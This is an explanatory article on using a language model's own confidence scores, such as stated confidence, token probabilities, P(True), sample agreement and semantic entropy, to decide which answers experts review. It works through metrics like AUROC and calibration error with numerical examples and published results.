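# Using a language model's own confidence and inconsistency to choose which answers humans review

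## What does it mean to let a model's own uncertainty decide what experts check?

Organisations use language models to answer questions about medical records, financial reports and scientific claims. Some of the answers are wrong in ways that only an expert would notice, and expert time is scarce. As *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes, an assistant usually produces more answers than people can review before users see them, so somebody has to decide which ones to check, and the rest reach users unreviewed.

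One way to choose which answers humans review is a *confidence trigger*, a rule that sends an answer to a human when the model that wrote it, the *policy model*, has a low confidence score for that answer. The score may be a probability that the model writes beside its answer, a number computed from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, or the degree to which its repeated answers to the same question agree.

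An expert's check can correct an answer in everyday use before anyone relies on it, or provide a label or reward that developers use to train the model. An error that doesn't trigger a check does extra damage in training if developers treat unchecked answers as correct, because the model is then rewarded for the mistake.

The idea is older than today's chatbots. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied programs that classify online comments as toxic or harmless. Their system sent a fixed number of comments to human moderators and relied on the classifier for the rest. Sending the comments the classifier was least certain about worked consistently better than the common practice of sending those it rated most toxic.

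### Language models, tokens, sampling and reinforcement learning

A language model uses a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters) to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The program picks a piece, appends it to the text and repeats (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces gives the probability of the whole answer, which some confidence scores are based on.

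A language model writes in pieces called *tokens*. A token is typically shorter than a word and longer than a letter, though common words and punctuation marks have their own tokens. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Digits are tokens too, so when a model writes that it is 95% sure, it produces the "95" by the same process as any other word. Nothing in that process forces the number to match how often the model is right.

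*Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called the *temperature*, written τ, controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token *i* a raw score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If three candidate tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. How much repeated answers disagree therefore depends on the temperature as well as the question.

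*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rating the answers it writes and adjusting its parameters so that highly rated answers become more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy model* because, in this field, "the policy" is the system that chooses actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the version based on human judgement in three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a second model to predict them, then optimise the first model against those predicted ratings. A newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

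### A thousand answers and two hundred reviews

Suppose a policy model writes 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong, and experts have time to review 200 answers. Suppose also, as Kivlichan and colleagues did, that an expert who sees a wrong answer always corrects it.

The people running the system could use a confidence score in three ways. They could rank the answers and review the 200 with the lowest scores. They could set a threshold and review every answer that falls below it, however many there are. Or they could use the scores of the unreviewed answers to estimate how many errors got through. Software often uses the same score for all three, although a score that ranks answers well can be useless for estimating the number of errors.

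Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and experts can check only 200. If they choose answers at random, they find about 40 errors. If they check the answers ranked most uncertain, a perfect ranking would let them find all 200. Real signals fall between these two results. For example, if the 200 top-ranked answers include 110 errors, 90 remain among the 800 unchecked answers.

| Queue | Errors among 200 reviewed | Errors among 800 unreviewed | Error rate of the unreviewed | Accuracy after correction |
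|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 40 | about 160 | 20% | 84% |
| Example signal | 110 | 90 | 11.25% | 91% |
| Perfect ranking | 200 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the general relation. If $\pi_0$ is the error rate of all the answers, $b$ the share that experts review and $R$ the share of errors that end up in the queue, then

$$\text{error rate of the unreviewed} = \pi_0\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

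In the example, the error rate among unreviewed answers is 0.20 × 0.45 / 0.80 = 0.1125. Once the model's overall error rate and the budget are fixed, this rate can be calculated from the share of errors caught, and vice versa, so reporting both adds no information. The last column of the table follows from a formula by Kivlichan and colleagues, in which accuracy after review equals the model's own accuracy plus the budget times the *review efficiency*, the share of reviewed answers that were wrong. In the example, accuracy after review is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.91.

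Published figures use different denominators for those 90 missed errors, which are 11.25% of the unreviewed answers, 9% of all answers and 45% of all errors. Park and colleagues report the share of all errors missed, which would be 80% if experts reviewed a random fifth of the answers. The 55% error rate inside the queue is not an estimate of the model's overall error rate, because the trigger picked those answers for looking doubtful.

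Reviewing an error also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed, so assuming it does overstates the benefit of any confidence trigger. In a test built from 720 answers, half of them wrong, Park and colleagues compared a queue ordered by risk of error with one that also weighed how severe the error was and how easily the available evidence would correct it. With a fifth of the answers reviewed, both queues missed about 60% of the errors, which was close to the best possible. But after repair, 88.1% of the errors remained with the risk queue and 71.6% with the other. The test used fixed rules in place of human reviewers, so the gap may be a different size with people.

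### Accepting answers above a threshold

Under *selective prediction* a system accepts an answer only when its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the answer to someone else. Write $s_i$ for the score of answer *i*, let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N_t$ be the number of answers, out of *N*, that score at least *t*. *Coverage* is the share of answers accepted without review, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them:

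$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{N_t}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i:\,s_i \ge t}(1-y_i)$$

Suppose the signal in the example takes only two values. The 200 answers in the queue score 0.60, and 90 of them are right. The other 800 score 0.95, and 710 of them are right. A threshold of 0.90 gives a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 11.25%. A threshold of 0.50 accepts every answer, which raises the risk to 20%.

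The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) notes that lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The curve shows what share of answers can skip expert review at a tolerable level of risk. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

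Even a score that ranks answers perfectly lets some errors through when there are more errors than reviews. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) states that, for a model with overall accuracy *a*, a perfect ranking accepts no errors until coverage exceeds *a*, and beyond that point the accuracy of the accepted answers is *a* divided by the coverage. In the example, a perfect ranking with only 100 reviews would still leave 100 errors among the 900 accepted answers, or 11.1%. The imperfect signal reaches nearly the same error rate with twice as many reviews.

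The right threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are. Under the scheme in *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), if a right answer gains one unit and an accepted wrong answer loses four, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Using this rule means assuming that a score of 0.80 corresponds to an 80% chance.

### Ranking well and meaning what the number says

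*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match how often the answers are right. If scores are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared confidence signals only on discrimination. They reasoned that a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well.

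The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its name comes from a graph, but it has a simpler reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

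Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 78,100 of them and ties in 73,800. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is about 0.72.

For calibration the usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into *B* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in its bin:

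$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

In the example, the low-confidence group has a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.45, while the high-confidence group has 0.95 and 0.8875. The model is overconfident in both groups, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.08.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

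$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the example scores 0.137. The score reflects both calibration and ranking, so it is a fair overall measure but a poor way to judge a review queue. Kivlichan and colleagues found that it did not correlate well with how their moderators and classifiers performed together.

A model can be perfectly calibrated while its confidence is useless for picking out errors. A policy model that gave all 1,000 answers 80% confidence would have an ECE of zero, because 80% of them are correct. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and experts would find about 40 errors in their 200 reviews, the same as if they had chosen answers at random.

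Subtracting 0.10 from every score in the example changes the two values to 0.50 and 0.85 and halves the ECE, from 0.08 to 0.04. The queue stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed. Gulati and Wunder make this point for any strictly increasing transformation of a score. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that order-preserving recalibration cannot improve which answers a system accepts at a given coverage.

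The subtraction does affect the other uses of the score. A threshold left at 0.90 accepted 800 answers before the subtraction and accepts none after it. The natural way to estimate the number of errors in the unreviewed pile is to add up one minus the confidence for each answer. That estimate rises from 40 to 120 after the subtraction, while the true number remains 90.

A clinical case shows what this does to a real workload. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had a model decide, for 136 patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma, whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment. Clinicians had already settled the right answers, so the study could simulate different orders of review and count how much of the cohort clinicians had to see before patients with an uncorrected mistake fell to 5% of the whole:

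- 81.9% in random order
- 62.2% in order of the model's stated confidence
- 44.6% in order of a score built from clinicians' earlier corrections
- 29.8% with perfect knowledge of the errors

Stated confidence was useful for ranking answers but not for estimating the error rate. Its ECE was 0.278, and the error rate computed from it stayed above 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of the cohort, about 21 percentage points more than it took for the actual rate to reach 5%. A hospital that trusted the estimate would have kept reviewing after it had met its target. That is safer than stopping the review too early, as the overconfident scores in the worked example would do.

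### When most answers get the same score

A score cannot rank answers that all receive the same value. Suppose the policy model assigns 95% to 900 of its 1,000 answers and something lower to the other 100, which contain 60 errors. The first 100 reviews cover those lower-scored answers and find all 60 errors. The remaining 100 reviews must be chosen at random from the 900 answers tied at 95%, which contain 140 errors, so they find about 16. The total is about 76 errors, well short of the 110 in the main example.

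Some models give the same confidence score to a large share of their answers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 in 42.1% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. The rarer, lower scores still helped separate wrong answers from right ones, with AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini. But a reviewer who has time left after checking the low-scoring answers can't use the scores to choose among those that share the most common score, and for Gemini more than one in five of those answers is wrong.

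Ties also limit the choice of threshold. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used eight distinct confidence values across a dataset, with more than half of the answers at exactly 95%. Setting aside 23.6% of the answers brought accuracy on the rest to 97.9%. Reaching 98% required setting aside 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

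### Why AUROC does not settle what 200 reviews will find

A second signal might give its low score to 650 answers, including all 200 wrong ones, and its high score to the other 350, which are all right. Counting pairs as before gives exactly the same AUROC as the example's signal, 0.72. But with 200 reviews drawn at random from the 650 low-scoring answers, experts would find about 62 errors, compared with 110 using the first signal. With 650 reviews, they would find all 200 errors using the second signal and about 161 using the first.

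Gulati and Wunder proved why this can happen. For a given error rate, AUROC is a rescaled average of the share of errors caught at every possible review budget, from checking no answers to checking all of them. Budgets of 5% and 80% count equally in that average, though hardly anyone who needs a confidence trigger could have experts check 80% of the answers.

In one of their experiments, they had Qwen2.5 7B solve school mathematics problems and scored its answers in two ways. The first score was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the second came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The AUROCs were 0.873 and 0.858, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 5% of the answers under review, however, the first score caught 30.8% of the errors and the second caught 40.2%. When the review capacity is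 known in advance, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends counting the errors that fall within that capacity.

That count does not distinguish between kinds of error, and a confidence trigger is weakest at catching wrong answers that a model gives confidently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, in a test on financial questions, reviewing the fifth of answers with the lowest scores, computed from the models' outputs, caught between 7% and 25% of these confident errors. Reviewing a random fifth would catch 20%.

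## How is a confidence score read from the model that wrote the answer?

Suppose a policy model answers the same arithmetic problem ten times. It writes 42 six times, 40 three times and 7 once. A review system then has to decide whether an expert should check the answer 42 before a user sees it.

The confidence the model writes beside an answer is a judgement about that answer. The probability of the answer's tokens measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. The split among the ten answers shows how much the model's outputs vary from run to run. All three may correlate with correctness, but none is the probability that the answer is correct.

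### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used the instruction "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer". Software then finds the number in the reply and divides it by 100. This method needs only the model's text, so it works even when the model's owner hides the token probabilities.

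Researchers first got models to state their confidence by training them to do it. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each with the model's own answer and a target confidence. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so even a correct answer like 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low target, because GPT-3 was bad at most two-digit multiplication. In one version, the model gave its confidence as one of five words instead of a number, and learned from the training which band of probability each word stood for. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest".

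Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 for their confidence without training them to give it. Some prompts requested the answer and its probability together, while others requested the answer first and the probability in the next turn. The team also had the models list two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea came from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

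The same team let models choose a phrase from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", then converted the phrase into a number so that software could rank the answers. One conversion used a survey of 123 people on social media about what such phrases mean. The other used the model's accuracy on practice questions. If the answers it marked "Likely" were right 60% of the time, "Likely" became 0.60. The second method corrects for how a particular model uses the phrases, but it requires questions with known answers.

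Xiong and colleagues tried several more elaborate requests. In one, the model saw its answer in a fresh conversation and rated it there, on the theory that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. In another, the model split its solution into steps and gave a confidence $C_i$ for each, and the overall score was their product:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

If each step has a confidence of 95%, multiplying the confidences gives a score of 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten. The score therefore depends partly on how many steps the model divides its work into.

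### The probability of "true"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True), which also judges a finished answer but doesn't rely on the model writing a number. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False".
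3. Software reads the probability the model gives to "(A)" as its next output.

$$P(\text{True}) = p\bigl(\text{(A)} \mid \text{question, proposed answer, options}\bigr)$$

The result can take any value between 0 and 1, so it doesn't bunch on round numbers the way stated confidence does. Each proposed answer gets its own prompt, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. In the example, 42 and 40 could both score 0.8.

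Lin and colleagues had tested a similar score two months earlier, the probability of the word "True" after the answer, but they trained the model to produce it. Kadavath and colleagues showed that a prompt could largely replace that training. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and matched accuracy poorly. Adding 20 worked examples improved the match. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, much more on short answers than on code or long mathematical solutions.

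The basic version takes one extra call, in which the model processes the question and answer again and generates almost no text. The five-sample version also requires generating the samples, and the solved examples need labels. P(True) rates the text in the prompt regardless of who wrote it, and Kadavath and colleagues noted that a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from other text.

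### The probability of the wording

The cheapest score uses probabilities that the model has already calculated while writing. If an answer $s$ to question $x$ has tokens $s_1,\dots,s_N$, its sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities. Software usually adds their logarithms instead:

$$\log P(s\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ means the tokens before the *i*th. Each token's probability is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.73, while twenty such tokens give 0.12. A review queue that used this score would fill up with long answers.

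The usual correction is length normalisation, which divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Converted back from logarithms, this gives 0.9 for both answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say that the correction has had some practical success but has little theory behind it. It amounts to assuming that long answers are no more doubtful than short ones. It can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If nineteen tokens in a sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the twentieth, a date, has 0.2, the normalised score is still 0.91.

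Neither form separates uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to word it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The two correct answers have a combined probability of 0.9, but the most likely one scores only 0.5. Length normalisation doesn't help, since "Paris" may be a single token. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct wordings would help, but as Lin and colleagues point out, a complex claim has too many paraphrases to list.

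A false sentence can also have a high probability because it is a familiar kind of sentence. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the paraphrase problem because the answer is a single letter or digit. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, numbered the options 1 to 4 and read the model's probabilities for those digits immediately after the word "Answer:". Kadavath and colleagues found, however, that replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

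### Why the final answer looks certain after written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning already written. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the model only has to repeat the number, and it may give 42 a probability of 0.99. In another run on the same question, the reasoning may arrive at 7, and the model may give 7 a probability of 0.99 too. The probability of the final answer therefore leaves out the model's uncertainty about which reasoning to follow.

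If $r$ stands for a piece of reasoning and $a$ for a final answer, the probability of the answer over all the reasoning the model might have written is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

The probability of the final token gives $P(a\mid x,r)$ for the one $r$ that the model happened to write. In the example, each of the ten runs could give its own answer a probability of 0.99, while averaging over the runs gives 42 a probability of only about 0.6.

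A result from Merdjanovska and colleagues fits this account. On classification tasks, the AUROC of the probability Qwen3-32B gave to its label token fell from 0.623 to 0.529, close to guessing, when the model wrote out its reasoning. They don't explain the drop and didn't test this mechanism.

### Counting repeated answers

Running the model several times estimates the sum over reasoning directly. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed this as a way to get better answers: sample several lines of reasoning, ignore how they differ and keep the final answer that comes up most often. Later researchers used the size of the majority as a confidence score. With $K$ samples $a_1,\dots,a_K$ and most common answer $\hat a$, sample agreement is

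$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 6/10 = 0.6.

The system has to score the answer the user will see. Xiong and colleagues compare the samples with a given answer, which may not be the most common one. If the user will see a 40 from an earlier run, its score should be 0.3. Using the majority answer's 0.6 would make the 40 look twice as well supported as it is.

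The estimate from ten samples is also rough. If the model's true rate of answering 42 is 60%, the share in a batch of ten has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so another batch could easily give 50% or 70%. With four samples, agreement has only four possible values, so many answers in a queue will tie.

Agreement between sampled answers can be measured from the model's text alone, so it can replace token probabilities when they are unavailable. For this reason, Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples, and estimated P(True) by repeatedly asking the model whether the answer was true. Access to token probabilities varies by service and date. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI among the providers that don't return them, but Kumaran and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's own interface.

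At a temperature of zero, the model normally repeats itself, so agreement is 1 whatever the question. Del and colleagues sampled one model at 1.0 and two at 0.6, as each developer recommended, so the same agreement can mean different things for different models. Researchers can also create variation by changing the question. Xiong and colleagues tried paraphrasing it, and adding false hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." to see whether the model's answer changed.

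All these methods assume that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption statistically in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* and found that it often held across eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, its wrong answers will agree perfectly.

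### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting matching answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for sentences, because ten correct sentences may all be worded differently. Kuhn and colleagues introduced *semantic entropy* to solve this. Their method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups.

The grouping relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" makes a claim only as an answer to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Software checks entailment in both directions between each new answer and one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

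A second model makes the comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise entailment, and its decisions matched their own judgements in 92.7% of cases in one dataset and 95.5% in another. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, which they prompted to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral".

The probability of a group $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the wordings in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups:

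$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x)\qquad\qquad \text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

For the capital of France, the three wordings have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping "Paris" with "It's Paris" leaves two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of samples in each group instead. They call this discrete semantic entropy and report that it performs about as well. For the ten arithmetic answers it is

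$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

The entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. Higher entropy means more doubt, so a confidence trigger has to send the answers with the highest values to human review first.

Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the model had answered 42 six times and given a different answer in each of the other four runs, agreement would still be 0.6, but entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23. But entropy is calculated for the whole question, so the 42 and the 7 both get 0.90, although a reviewer would surely want to see the 7 first.

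Grouping can also overstate a model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998, a difference that probably didn't matter to anyone asking the question. The software put them in two groups and treated the model as uncertain, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse.

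Scoring a paragraph takes more steps, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model break each biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and averaged the entropies across each claim's questions. This gives a reviewer a score for each claim but requires many more model calls.

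Later work has changed the method. Farquhar and colleagues rescaled the group probabilities to add up to 1, because length normalisation could push a group's total above 1. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argued that the original measure lacked a proper theoretical basis and derived it from established measures of uncertainty in classification. Xiao and colleagues dropped the groups and gave each answer its own score, based on its similarity to the others. On a simple measure of shared words, "1998" and "1 October 1998" are one-third similar, so they count as partly agreeing.

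### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues decoded the network's internal activity just before it answered, and concluded that stated confidence and token probability each capture only part of the confidence information there. Different signals may therefore be worth combining. Del and colleagues take a weighted average of sample agreement and stated confidence:

$$\text{combined}=\lambda\cdot\text{agreement}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{stated confidence}$$

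λ is 0.5 by default. The stated confidence is averaged over only the samples that gave the most common answer, here 42, so the confidence that the model wrote beside 40 and 7 is left out. If the six runs that answered 42 had an average stated confidence of 0.9, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. The 0.75 does not mean that 42 has a 75% chance of being right, because it averages two numbers measured on different scales.

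Xiong and colleagues weight each sampled answer by the confidence the model stated for it, then divide the chosen answer's total weight by the total weight of all the samples. If six of ten runs answer 42 with an average confidence of 0.9, and the other four runs have an average confidence of 0.6, the score for 42 is 5.4 / (5.4 + 2.4) = 0.69. If the model states the same confidence every time, the weights cancel and the score is 0.6, the same as the unweighted share of runs that answered 42.

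### What the scores cost

Merdjanovska and colleagues counted Qwen3-32B's input and output tokens under each method on classification tasks and compared them with the tokens used when the prompt asked for a label but no confidence score.

| Score | What the software needs | Cost without written reasoning | Cost with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | Token probabilities | 1.0× | 1.0× |
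| Stated confidence | Text | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| Two guesses with stated confidence | Text | 2.3× | 1.6× |
| Agreement among four samples | Text | 4.0× | 4.1× |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | Text | 6.8× | 4.9× |

When a model reasons at length, asking it to state its confidence adds only a small fraction to the tokens it uses. Sampling multiplies the total, because each sample needs its own reasoning. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so ten samples could use 600,000 tokens on one question.

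Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers with each other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and if no two answers match, the software has to compare every pair. Kuhn and colleagues considered this extra computation minor compared with generating the answers, because the entailment model they used for the comparisons was so small.

### Missing scores and sensitive prompts

Sometimes the reply contains no usable score. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) tried confidence categories, different number ranges and worked examples to find a prompt that various models would follow. Kumaran and colleagues limited most of their models to three tokens per multiple-choice answer but had to allow DeepSeek 5,000 because it wrote at length despite the formatting instructions.

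Del and colleagues discarded replies in the wrong format and lost less than 1% of their questions. That is harmless in an experiment, but in everyday use the answer in such a reply may still reach a user, so it is sensible to send it to a reviewer.

The wording of the request also changes the scores. Del and colleagues had models rate the same finished reasoning under three different instructions, and on mathematics the AUROC ranged from 0.676 to 0.738. The lowest came from instructing the model to look for hedging and other signs of how certain the text was.

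Rewording the prompt can affect calibration far more than how confidence scores rank the answers. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one on science exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.234 to 0.065. The area under its accuracy-coverage curve, which depends on the ranking, rose only from 0.744 to 0.763.

### Favourite numbers, and how to spread them out

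Xiong and colleagues found that models' stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. To check whether a different scale would help, Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for a digit from 0 to 9. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B used seven of the ten digits, and most of its scores were 8 or 9.

Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to 8 as the first digit and to 0 as the second. The method replaces each digit with its average value under those probabilities:

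$$\text{confidence}=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95 as its confidence, where the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The first digit contributes 87 on average and the second contributes 4, so the score is 91. Another answer also marked 95 might have the same probabilities for the second digit, but a 95% chance of 9 and a 5% chance of 8 for the first, which gives 93.5. The two answers no longer tie, and the reviewer sees the one scored 91 first. Lin and colleagues used an early form of this method in 2022, averaging over the model's five most likely tokens.

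On the sentiment dataset where Qwen3-32B had used eight distinct values, the weighted version produced 630. With the weighting, reaching 98% accuracy on the accepted answers required setting aside 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%, with no extra calls to the model. The scores were still overconfident, and ECE averaged over four datasets was 0.234 with the weighting and 0.235 without it.

The formula treats the two digits as independent, but they aren't. The probabilities for the second digit come from a run in which the first was 9, and they might have been different after an 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this inaccuracy because the tens digit largely determines the result. The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token. Unlike plain stated confidence, it needs access to token probabilities.

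## How well do the signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

Confidence scores differ widely in how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. The signal in the worked example had an AUROC of 0.72, and published results range from about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to above 0.9.

### Three reasoning models on 17 tasks

Del and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of stated confidence with sample agreement. They tested three open models that reason at length before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, other sciences and a group labelled humanities, which included law and business. Most of the questions were multiple choice.

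Each model answered every question ten times and stated a confidence each time. The team then drew one, two, five or eight of the ten answers at random, calculated the AUROC, and repeated the draw many times so that no result depended on one lucky batch. These are the averages over models and tasks:

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
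| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Sample agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Sample agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With one sample, stated confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 70% of the time. Averaging it over eight samples raises that rate by 10 percentage points in mathematics but by only 4 to 5 points elsewhere. Outside mathematics, nearly all of the gain comes from the first five samples.

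Sample agreement starts lower because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves most answers tied. With eight samples, it still scores lower than stated confidence in all three averages, though it has moved ahead in law, physics, engineering and the AIME, a mathematics competition.

The combined score does better with two samples than either signal does with eight. Two samples are enough because, with equal weights, a disagreement between them lowers the score by 0.25, as much as a 50-point drop in stated confidence would. Stated confidence rarely varies that much, so nearly all the questions on which the samples disagree go to the front of the queue, and stated confidence determines the order of the rest. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as neither was close to zero.

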